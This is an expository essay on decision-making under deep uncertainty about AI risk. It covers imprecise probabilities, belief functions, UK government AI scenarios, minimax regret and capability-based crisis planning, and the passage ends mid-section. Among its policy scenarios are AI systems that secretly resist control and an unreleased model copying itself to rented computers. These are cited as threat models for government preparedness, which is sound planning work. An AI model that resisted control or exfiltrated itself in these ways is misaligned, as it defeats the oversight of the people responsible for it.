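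According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern may also arise because people suspect that whoever filled the urn has rigged it against them, and some experiments find the pattern less often than earlier ones did. The urn example shows that careful people can see a difference between known and unknown odds and want to act on it, but it doesn't prove that using a single probability is a mistake.

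### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability replaces a single probability distribution with all the distributions consistent with the evidence. For the urn, every distribution gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers compare the collection to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give an event are its lower and upper probabilities. The banker who would pay at most 0.2 for a ticket on a crash and sell it for at least 0.4 has a lower probability of 20% and an upper probability of 40% for the crash.

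Sometimes simple arithmetic determines the range. Suppose a regulator gives a 30% chance that a large AI supplier will have a week-long outage this decade, and a 20% chance that a payment network will. If she knows nothing about how the two outages are connected, the chance of both is somewhere from 0% to 20%, and the chance of at least one is from 30% to 50%. If she assumed they were independent, she would get 6% and 44%, but she has no evidence for that assumption.

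More often the range is a judgement. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator might say that an AI model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information. The evaluator could instead say 25% to 50%, meaning that an error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one.

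A collection also preserves agreement that averaging can destroy. One adviser gives an AI outage and a bank failure a 10% chance each, another gives them 50% each, and both think the two events are independent. The advisers therefore put the chance of both events happening at 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But their average for each event alone is 30%, so the chance of both would be only 9% if the events were independent. The averaged probabilities therefore treat the events as connected, even though both advisers think they are independent.

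### Belief and plausibility

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which an analyst divides the evidence into a share that supports an event, a share that counts against it and a remainder that does neither. "Belief" is the share in favour, and "plausibility" is that share plus the remainder.

Suppose investigators want to know whether an AI control system caused a power cut. An engineer they consider 60% reliable says it did. If she is unreliable, her report is not evidence either way. Belief that the AI system caused the power cut is therefore 60% and plausibility is 100%, because the other 40% is not evidence of another cause.

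The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* points out that every belief figure of this kind is also the lower end of some set of probabilities. The theory adds a way to combine separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a second engineer, 50% reliable, blames lightning alone. There is a 30% chance that only the first engineer is reliable, 20% that only the second is, and 20% that neither is. The remaining 30% falls on both being reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other. Under Dempster's rule, the investigators discard that 30% and scale up the rest, so belief in the AI explanation becomes 43% and plausibility 71%. A later rule by Ronald Yager counts that 30% as ignorance, which gives a belief of 30% and a plausibility of 80%.

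The choice of rule matters most when experts disagree sharply. In a version of an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% sure that a cyberattack caused a power cut and gives a software bug a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that an operator caused it and also gives the bug a 1% chance. Dempster's rule assigns 100% belief to the bug because it is the only explanation that both experts allow. Yager's rule assigns the bug only 0.01% and treats the rest as ignorance, which is closer to what most people would conclude.

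### Possibility theory

Zadeh also proposed possibility theory, which suits evidence that only lets people rank outcomes by how surprising they would be. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it would be no surprise, and at least one outcome must score 1. A hospital engineer might give an AI outage of about an hour a score of 1, about a day 0.7, about a week 0.3, and about a month 0.1.

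The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest score in the group, not the sum. An outage of a week or more therefore has a possibility of 0.3. A second measure, necessity, is how firmly the evidence supports an outcome, and it equals 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. The necessity of an outage shorter than a week is therefore 1 minus 0.3, or 0.7.

When the engineer's evidence is nested, so that each weaker conclusion includes the stronger ones, these two figures are the same as plausibility and belief. In other cases, taking the highest score can mislead. Ten unrelated ways for the system to fail, each with a possibility of 0.1, have a combined possibility of only 0.1, even though the number of ways should matter to anyone worried about the hospital.

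### The CSET brief

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) applies belief and plausibility to AI catastrophe. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn illustrates the difference with a die on which you have seen only three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. He writes such a state as three shares that add up to 1, here 1/6 for a star, 2/6 against and 3/6 unknown. To get a probability, he divides the share in favour by the total of the shares for and against. This gives 1/3, the same as estimating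 from the sides you have seen.

The same probability can come from very different evidence. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have 25% of the evidence in favour and 75% against, or 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

Lohn applies this to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a sceptical group put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might see 49.95% of the evidence as pointing against it, while the worried group sees 0.15% against and almost everything else as unknown. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn accepts that the groups' stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the case for it, and nobody asked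 them for these separate figures.

His formula for the probability is weak because it assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same way as the known evidence. That is tolerable when half of a die is unknown, but hard to defend when 99.6% of the evidence is. If an expert has 15% in favour and nothing against, the formula gives a probability of 100%.

The brief also gives an example in which an analyst combines the judgments of two independent experts, one 15% confident in catastrophe and the other 20%. The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%. The table lists belief first, then plausibility.

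| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is unknown | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| All of it is evidence against catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

In the second row, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% represents disagreement between them. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, which gives catastrophe a probability of 3/71, or 4.2%, lower than either expert's own figure. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if everyone started at 50%, because each expert's evidence then counts against catastrophe. But if everyone started at 1%, then 15% and 20% are large increases, and combining the experts' independent evidence gives 81%.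 An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started has no good reason to report 4.2%.

Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for experts who are not independent because they have read the same articles. With the figures in the last row, it gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%. He calls the disagreement between methods an important shortcoming, and accepts that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication, and the two extra questions would help with that even if nobody used the combination rules. But a minister could easily mistake a plausibility of 99.7% for near certainty, when it means only that almost no evidence counts against the catastrophe.

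### Deciding with a range

A range is enough for some decisions. If a shock would cost 100 and complete protection against it costs 1, protection is worth buying when the chance of the shock is above 1%. If the range is 2% to 10%, the expected loss without protection is between 2 and 10, so protection is worth buying at every probability in the range and nobody needs to narrow it.

If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10, and the committee is divided. A government then needs to choose one of several decision rules.

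In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized a worst-case rule, under which people judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. The worst expected result is a loss of 10 without protection and 1 with it, so they buy protection. A permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that at least one member of the committee considers best. Not buying is better at 0.1% and buying is better at 10%, so the rule allows both.

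A third approach gives the upper end of the range a weight w and the lower end the rest. People then buy protection if

10w + 0.1(1 − w) > 1,

which is true when w is above 0.9/9.9, or about 9%. Only someone who gives very little weight to the upper end would go without. Ellsberg's own rule mixes the worst case with a best estimate. With a best estimate of 0.5%, people would buy unless their confidence in that estimate was at least about 95%. (Minimax regret, another option, needs no probabilities.)

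The worst-case rule works well here partly because the protection is harmless. If the protection could itself cause a loss of 100, with a probability between 0% and 12%, its worst expected result would be a loss of 13 and the rule would reject it. Restricting an AI system that defends computer networks could carry this kind of risk. The rule then favours whichever option people have studied more, which may not be the safer one.

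### Where the bounds come from

Someone who objects to a probability of exactly 1% can also object to a range that starts at exactly 0.1%. Moving the lower end from 0.9% to 1.1% would settle the decision above, and few people could defend either figure. A range of possible ranges has the same problem, because its ends must also be exact. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that people should use a single probability.

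Defenders reply that every model of belief simplifies, and that people should use as much detail as the problem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with physics, where a physicist can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when predicting tides. According to Levi, a single number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for a person who is perfectly clear about their own opinion. This justifies using a range but doesn't determine where the range should end. The better answer is that small errors in the bounds are harmless unless they move a bound across the break-even point. An adviser can therefore focus on whether the evidence rules out probabilities on one side of that point, and say so if it doesn't.

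### Ranges that do not narrow

Someone who begins with a range of 0% to 100% can never learn from evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Updating on evidence doesn't change the probabilities at 0% and 100%, and the others still fill every point in between, so the range stays the same.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and recommended starting from something slightly less extreme. One of his models gives an event that has happened in s of n years a range from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2) for the next year. With no data the range is still 0% to 100%, but it narrows as data accumulate. Ten event-free years give 0% to 16.7%, with Laplace's answer of 8.3% in the middle. The upper end takes 198 event-free years to fall to 1%, which is a long time to wait for a decision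 about AI. The model does overcome belief inertia, although the number 2 in the formula is a choice.

Evidence can also settle a decision while widening the range. Suppose a warning sign is five times as likely if the shock is coming as if it is not. One such sign moves the range from 0.1%–10% to 0.5%–36%, and a second, independent one moves it to 2.4%–74%. The range is then much wider than at the start, but all of it is above the 1% break-even point.

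A stranger case is dilation, in which new information turns a precise probability into a range. Suppose someone who knows whether an AI model is safe writes the true answer, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. You can't tell which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "safe" showing. Before the toss you gave heads 50%, but now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the model is safe. If you know nothing about the model's safety, your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The philosopher Roger White considers this absurd, since you seem to have learned nothing about the coin. Defenders answer that each committee member has reasoned correctly, since a member who was 90% sure that the model was safe should now be 90% sure of heads. The example shows that a narrow range does not always mean there is plenty of evidence.

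### Choices left open

A permissive rule can also let people miss a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets offered one after the other, adapted here as contracts on whether a government will pass an AI licensing law. The first loses 10 if the law passes and wins 15 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 if the law passes and loses 10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains 5 whatever happens. A person with a single probability always has a reason to take at least one, because the first has a positive expected value if the law's chance of passing is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. But the permissive rule allows a person whose range is 0% to 100% to turn down both.

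Several philosophers replied that some rules for making decisions with ranges of probabilities do forbid refusing both contracts, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. Others think that refusing both can be reasonable. That view is hard to accept if the person knows from the start that both contracts will be offered, since they can compare whole plans and see that taking both beats taking neither. If the second offer is a surprise, refusing the first is easier to defend.

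Defenders also say that it is sometimes right to leave the choice open. If the evidence doesn't show whether protection is worth buying, a rule that hides this is no better than one that admits it. A minister still has to act, but can then decide openly on other grounds, such as who would bear the loss or whether the choice is reversible.

Ranges are also harder to check against events. Squared error gives forecasters a strict incentive to report the single probability they hold, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no scoring formula that produces a single number can do the same for ranges. Philosophers have proposed weaker standards for ranges, but for now this is a serious drawback, because a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" is never wrong, even though the answer is useless.

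### A range compared with a point and a confidence level

An adviser could instead say "1%, low confidence". Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk researchers that it is best to give a probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it, such as strong, moderate or weak. But a minister who hears "low confidence" can't tell whether 10% is a serious possibility or whether the adviser means 0.5% to 2%. If the adviser gives a range of 0.1% to 10%, the minister knows that 10% is a serious possibility and can see that the break-even point of 1% lies inside the range.

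The range leaves out where the adviser thinks the truth probably lies. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin compare two tennis matches, one where you know nothing about the players and another where you know that one player is far better, but not which one. The chance that the first server wins might range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in both, but in the second match the values near the ends are much more credible than those in the middle. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore attach a measure of reliability to each probability in the range. Lyon (2017) adds a best guess to the range and reports evidence that the extra information helps when combining several people's estimates.

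An adviser could give a probability to each value in the range, but these could then be averaged into a single number again. If 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is 5.05% and the minister should buy protection. Defenders of subjective probability would welcome that answer. An adviser who reports only the range avoids claiming that the two ends are equally likely, and for an unprecedented AI shock there may be no evidence for that claim.

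## Scenarios and plans that do without probabilities

Protection against a shock might be worth buying only if the chance of the shock is above 1%. A minister whose adviser puts the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 10% then can't tell whether to buy it. Scenario planners avoid this problem by comparing how each policy would fare in several futures, without saying how likely those futures are.

### The UK government's AI scenarios

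The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, has produced two sets of AI scenarios. It prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026. Both leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test their policies against each scenario.

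The 2023 team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, the open questions that matter most and have the least certain answers. These were capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, a few big companies might control most systems, or many small firms and open-source developers might run their own. Two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties give 32 possible combinations.

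To shorten the list, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different questions for pairs that were implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three questions still have eight possible sets of answers. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the team chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. It wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every critical uncertainty.

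The final five are not necessarily the five most likely of the 32 futures. The elimination was a judgement about what could happen, but the vote was about what was worth discussing, so an expert could reasonably vote for a future they thought unlikely.

For the 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and all the stories but kept most of the framework. After comments from reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, because a hospital, for example, could use AI in every ward and still employ as many nurses as before. It also moved limits on computing power and data into the question about capability. The six critical uncertainties are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

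| 2026 scenario | AI progress to 2030 | What happens | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Businesses limit AI's autonomy, growth barely rises and few sectors lose many jobs | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best, and misuse spreads | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms | None |
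| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and some systems secretly resist control | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI |

Some of the changes corrected the logic of the earlier scenarios. GO-Science raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly replace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it. It lowered capability in Open Frontier from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would describe a slowdown. It also merged two scenarios about advanced AI because they overlapped, and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with opportunities. In 2023 the team had excluded mostly favourable futures because most of its experts thought these would require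 government action.

Other changes reflect progress in AI. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2024, leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take a person about 12 hours. So even the lowest capability score in the new edition means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The scores are only approximate. The story for Slow Burn gives access a 3, but an annex to the same document says GO-Science raised it from 1 to 2.

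GO-Science put likelihood estimates outside the scope of its work. There are good reasons for this beyond any general doubt about probabilities. The scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their five probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new, which nobody expects. A forecaster could more easily give probabilities to the three rates of progress, because AI can't both slow down and take off by 2030.

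The document still contains judgements of likelihood throughout. The ends of each scale mark the lowest and highest outcomes that GO-Science considers plausible, and it finds that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. GO-Science also generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to wider adoption, though it accepts that law, cost or distrust could prevent this. None of the five current scenarios combines very capable AI with low use. The 2023 set included one that did, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but that combination was lost in the merger.

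In 2023, GO-Science also named some "low regret" areas for policy, including reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. It reasoned that progress in these areas would improve every scenario. This is a useful first filter, but it leaves out the policies' downsides. To choose between policies, officials need to compare what each one would gain and lose in each future.

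### Measuring regret

The three rates of progress are enough for a simple comparison. Suppose a government can wait, prepare by training staff and building backup systems, or restrict the most capable AI. The invented payoffs below combine benefits and drawbacks into one number, and higher is better.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | 4 | −20 |
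| **Prepare** | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| **Restrict** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No policy is best in every column. The worst-case rule compares policies by their lowest payoff. By that measure, restricting ranks first at 2, followed by preparing at 0 and waiting at −20.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best policy for that future. If progress is slow, a government that prepares gets 7 when it could have had 10 by waiting, so its regret is 3.

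| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| **Prepare** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Restrict** | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The rule picks preparing, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Preparing is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 4 points behind the best.

Climate economists have used both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models linking the economy and the climate, describes decisions under the worst-case rule as often too conservative. The payoff table shows a possible reason, since restricting scores 5 points lower than preparing in each of the two milder futures and 4 points higher in a take-off.

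Minimizing regret does not always lead to a moderate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published parts, derives policies from them, and compares the policies by their largest regret. This comparison favours faster cuts in emissions. The paper uses probabilities to average over uncertain numbers within each version, but assigns none to the versions themselves. Planners can therefore use probabilities where they trust them and do without them elsewhere.

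One weakness of minimax regret is that a rejected option can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes an emergency shutdown of all advanced AI, with payoffs of −5, −3 and 10. Its largest regret is 15, so the government would reject it. But the shutdown raises the best payoff in a take-off to 10, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 10, while that of restricting stays at 8. The government would therefore switch from preparing to restricting. The worst-case rule does not have this problem, since a policy's lowest payoff doesn't depend on the other policies.

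### Robust decision making

A table with three policies and three futures leaves out most of what could vary. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making to examine many more cases by computer. Lempert describes the aim as making better decisions without better predictions, both in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) and in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out the method's four steps as a cycle. A hypothetical fund to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI can illustrate these steps.

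1. **Structuring the decision.** Officials and other interested people agree on a goal, such as keeping long-term unemployment below 3%. They list the policies they could adopt and the factors they cannot predict, including how fast firms replace workers and how long retraining takes. They also need a computer model that connects policies and factors to results.
2. **Generating cases.** Analysts run the model with many combinations of those factors. Lempert speaks of thousands to millions of runs. Each run shows how one plan performs in one possible future.
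3. **Discovering scenarios.** A statistical program searches for what the failures have in common. Say the fund misses its goal in 1,500 of 10,000 runs. The program might find 1,400 runs in which firms replace more than 3% of workers a year and retraining takes over 18 months, and the fund fails in 1,200 of them. This short description covers 80% of all the failures, and the fund fails in 86% of the runs that fit it.
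4. **Weighing trade-offs.** Officials compare the cost of fixing the weakness, perhaps with shorter courses, against the failures it would prevent. They can then change the plan and go through the cycle again until they settle on one that holds up well.

Robust decision making starts from a strategy and looks for futures in which it fails, which Lempert calls conducting the analysis "backwards". GO-Science, by contrast, wrote its scenarios before it had any policy to test. In this example, robust decision making produces a scenario of fast job losses combined with slow retraining. Because the scenario describes conditions in which the plan fails, it concerns something officials can act on.

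The number of failures depends on the range analysts choose for each factor and how they spread the runs across it. A wider range for job losses, for example, would produce more failures. Reading the 1,500 failures as a 15% chance that the fund will fail would wrongly treat these choices as a forecast.

Planners in California's Sacramento region used the method on their 2016 transport plan, which had to improve mobility and fairness while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Lempert (2020) recommends it when uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and there are many ways to hedge. For simpler systems, where people can foresee an action's effects without a computer model, he suggests ordinary scenario planning.

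AI's effects on society are complex enough to warrant robust decision making, but there is no trustworthy model to run. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found no models with tested parameters linking AI capabilities to changes in society. Transport planners can at least check their models against traffic counts. Analysts could run several rival models, as the climate team did with its 100 versions, but the runs would not reveal a cause of failure that all the models omit. For now, robust decision making is easier to apply to a narrow decision, such as the size of a retraining fund, than to AI policy as a whole.

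### A probability that nobody stated

The main objection to all of this is that people who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had one. It is the same argument as with the hospital managers deciding whether to pay for a backup supplier, and the payoff table makes it precise. Suppose only slow progress and take-off are possible, and let p be the probability of take-off. The expected payoffs are:

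- waiting: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
- preparing: 7(1 − p) + 0p = 7 − 7p
- restricting: 2(1 − p) + 4p = 2 + 2p

If p is the chance of a take-off, preparing is better than waiting when 23p is greater than 3, which means p is above about 13%. Restricting is better than preparing when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. A government that prepares has therefore acted as if the chance of a take-off were between 13% and 56%. If its officials privately think the chance is 1%, they should have waited, but they would not learn this from a minimax regret calculation.

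When all three futures are possible, an outsider can infer less from the government's choice. If continued progress has a 20% chance, preparing is better than waiting once the chance of take-off exceeds about 7%. If continued progress has a chance above 43%, preparing is better even when take-off is impossible. An outsider who sees the government preparing therefore can't tell whether it fears a take-off or simply expects progress to continue.

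Another objection to scenarios is that detail makes a future easier to picture, so people may think it more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also have broken down for many other reasons.

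Sarma and colleagues report a similar complaint about detailed AI scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which follows one path from existing systems to AI that improves itself. Critics say a series of steps can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Supporters reply that a detailed story lets critics point to the step they doubt. Both are right, and a reader can use the steps to find disagreements without believing the whole story. An official can also test a budget against a single event, such as the 2028 fall in AI share prices in Slow Burn, without expecting the rest of the scenario to come true.

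Finally, planners have to decide which futures to include. If they considered take-off implausible and left it out of the table, the lowest payoffs would be 4 for waiting, 7 for preparing and 2 for restricting. The worst-case rule would then select preparing instead of restricting. Leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while under this rule any future that is included counts fully, however unlikely it is. Planners who say only that a scenario is "plausible" have made a rough judgement of probability without stating the threshold they used.

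### What planners reply

Planners can accept that a choice implies something about probabilities and still object to starting with them. Lempert uses a map whose axes are the probability of business as usual and the probability of a future that calls for a drastic response. Its areas show which strategy is best for people with different expectations. Analysts work out the consequences first, then ask which beliefs would justify each strategy. In the two-future example, someone who gives take-off 15% and someone who gives it 50% can both support preparing without settling their disagreement. They would need to settle it only if one of them went below 13% or above 56%.

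This is a good reply when the range of beliefs that supports a plan is wide, as it is here. When the range is narrow, the officials learn from the map that their choice depends on a probability they have not been able to estimate. That is still useful, because they can see where more research would help.

The implied probability is also only as reliable as the payoff estimates. If waiting led to a loss of 200 rather than 20 in a take-off, preparing would be better whenever the probability of a take-off exceeded about 1.5%. People often disagree about the size of a disaster at least as much as about its odds, so a precise figure of 13% would misrepresent what the officials believe. But the same arithmetic lets anyone justify a precaution by imagining a larger disaster, and a planner who refuses to discuss probability has little basis for objecting.

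The most practical reply is to invent a better policy. Suppose the government prepares now and also passes a law allowing it to restrict AI quickly if clear signs of a take-off appear. Keeping this power ready has a small downside, so the payoffs might be 7, 7 and 3. The largest regret falls to 3 and the lowest payoff rises to 3, so this plan is best under both minimax regret and the worst-case rule. If only slow progress and take-off are possible, it also has the highest expected payoff whenever the chance of take-off is between about 12% and 83%. More people can therefore agree on one plan. The improvement depends on the signs appearing early enough for the government to act.

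Planners have a weaker answer to the objection about choosing scenarios. They can make the choice openly, as GO-Science did by describing its eliminations and vote, or use a computer to find scenarios in which a plan would fail. Someone still has to set the range for each factor, and nobody can include a factor they have not thought of. Some people also need likelihoods. Insurance underwriters, for example, have to price some scenarios.

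### Combining forecasts with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people, and how governments should use them. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to stop treating any single forecast date as a target to plan around. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter greatly and needs preparation. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

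The review still finds some use for forecasts. It treats trends in computing power and investment as fairly reliable signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. It also recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change under different policies. These estimates are closer to what decision-makers need, though the evidence for them is often even weaker than the evidence for a single probability.

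Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much they depend on when very capable AI arrives. Expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and international forums would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is slow. When a policy depends on timing, they want governments to state the assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider it.

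The right signal for action depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measured, but governments have to set up ways to deliver it beforehand, because new benefit systems can take years to legislate. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

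One trigger they propose for revising assumptions of slow progress is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. AI may already be close to this. GO-Science cites an April 2026 study by the research organisation Epoch AI which, according to its title, found evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. People could argue for a long time over whether "some tasks" is enough. Sarma and colleagues expect such arguments. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and other striking milestones without much change in policy, and they warn against tripwires that set off an automatic response. A trigger can still be useful if it requires officials to review their plans by a fixed date but leaves the conclusions to them.

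The review disputes a common argument for preparing early, that being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. It argues that early action has drawbacks that are hard to see, such as research nobody pursues and small companies that cannot afford to comply with the rules, and that the argument could justify almost any spending. It instead favours measures that are useful across many futures. This does not fully solve the problem, because such measures also compete for money and some may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready if very capable AI arrived within a few years. In the payoff table, restricting would become the minimax-regret choice if preparing yielded less than −4 in a take-off instead of 0.

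### From scenarios to what a government must be able to do

A minister with a good set of scenarios still has to decide which staff to hire and which legal powers to seek. Armed forces and emergency services use capability-based planning for such decisions. They start from a range of possible crises, work out what they would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to abilities that many crises would require. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI.

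They argue that governments rely too heavily on predicting the right crisis. Influenza topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials therefore have to estimate the probability of a new kind of AI crisis before they can decide whether to assess it.

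A concrete scenario makes gaps in preparation easier to see. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. Somebody must notice, one agency must take charge, and officials need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. Officials can check today whether all of this is in place without knowing how likely the event is.

Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each group, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they chose the most severe one. They also listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing the deployment of a model.

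For each capability and scenario, a rater first judges whether the capability meets a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could substitute for it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same answers. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least fairly effective and does no serious harm. A worst-case rule counts only scenarios that threaten human existence and capabilities that have no substitute.

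In a trial, mobilising government institutions and organising joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the trial's 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail.

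The trial covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per judgement, and they put little weight on the rankings. A full version would need thousands of expert judgements, many about actions no government has ever taken. The method also shows only what governments would need, so each country would have to check separately what it already has.

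Mengesha and colleagues give the scenarios no weights, but they admit that this is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then determines the result. In an American list of 15 national emergencies, 12 were about terrorism. On a simple count, a capability useful only against terrorists would score 80%, while one useful in every other emergency would score 20%. Weights could correct this, but the planners would then need the probabilities they had hoped to avoid. Choosing the most severe scenarios may have tilted the AI list similarly. Each of its scenarios fits at least two of GO-Science's five futures, but most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn.

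The paper's most immediate proposals depend less on that mix. It recommends that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check in advance which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they would work with. Both steps cost little, so even a small chance of such a crisis would justify them.

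## Events that nobody has listed

Scenario planners can only write about events that somebody has thought of. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they assign probabilities to a list of outcomes, because the next shock from AI may not be on the list. Defenders of subjective probability think a forecaster can reserve some probability for outcomes that are not on it, but Kay and King think an incomplete list undermines the probabilities of everything on it.

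### Why a forecast needs a complete list

A probability distribution divides 100% among outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, so the list of outcomes has to be complete. Suppose an analyst wants to know what would cause a national payment system to stop for a day. She gives a software fault 50%, a cyberattack 30% and a power cut 20%. Because these add up to 100%, she has also given every other cause a probability of zero, including a flood of transactions from AI agents that react to one another.

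New evidence alone won't correct this. If engineers rule out a power cut, she can remove it and scale up the others, to 62.5% for a software fault and 37.5% for a cyberattack. But Bayes' theorem multiplies the probabilities she already has, so it can't raise the probability of a cause that starts at zero.

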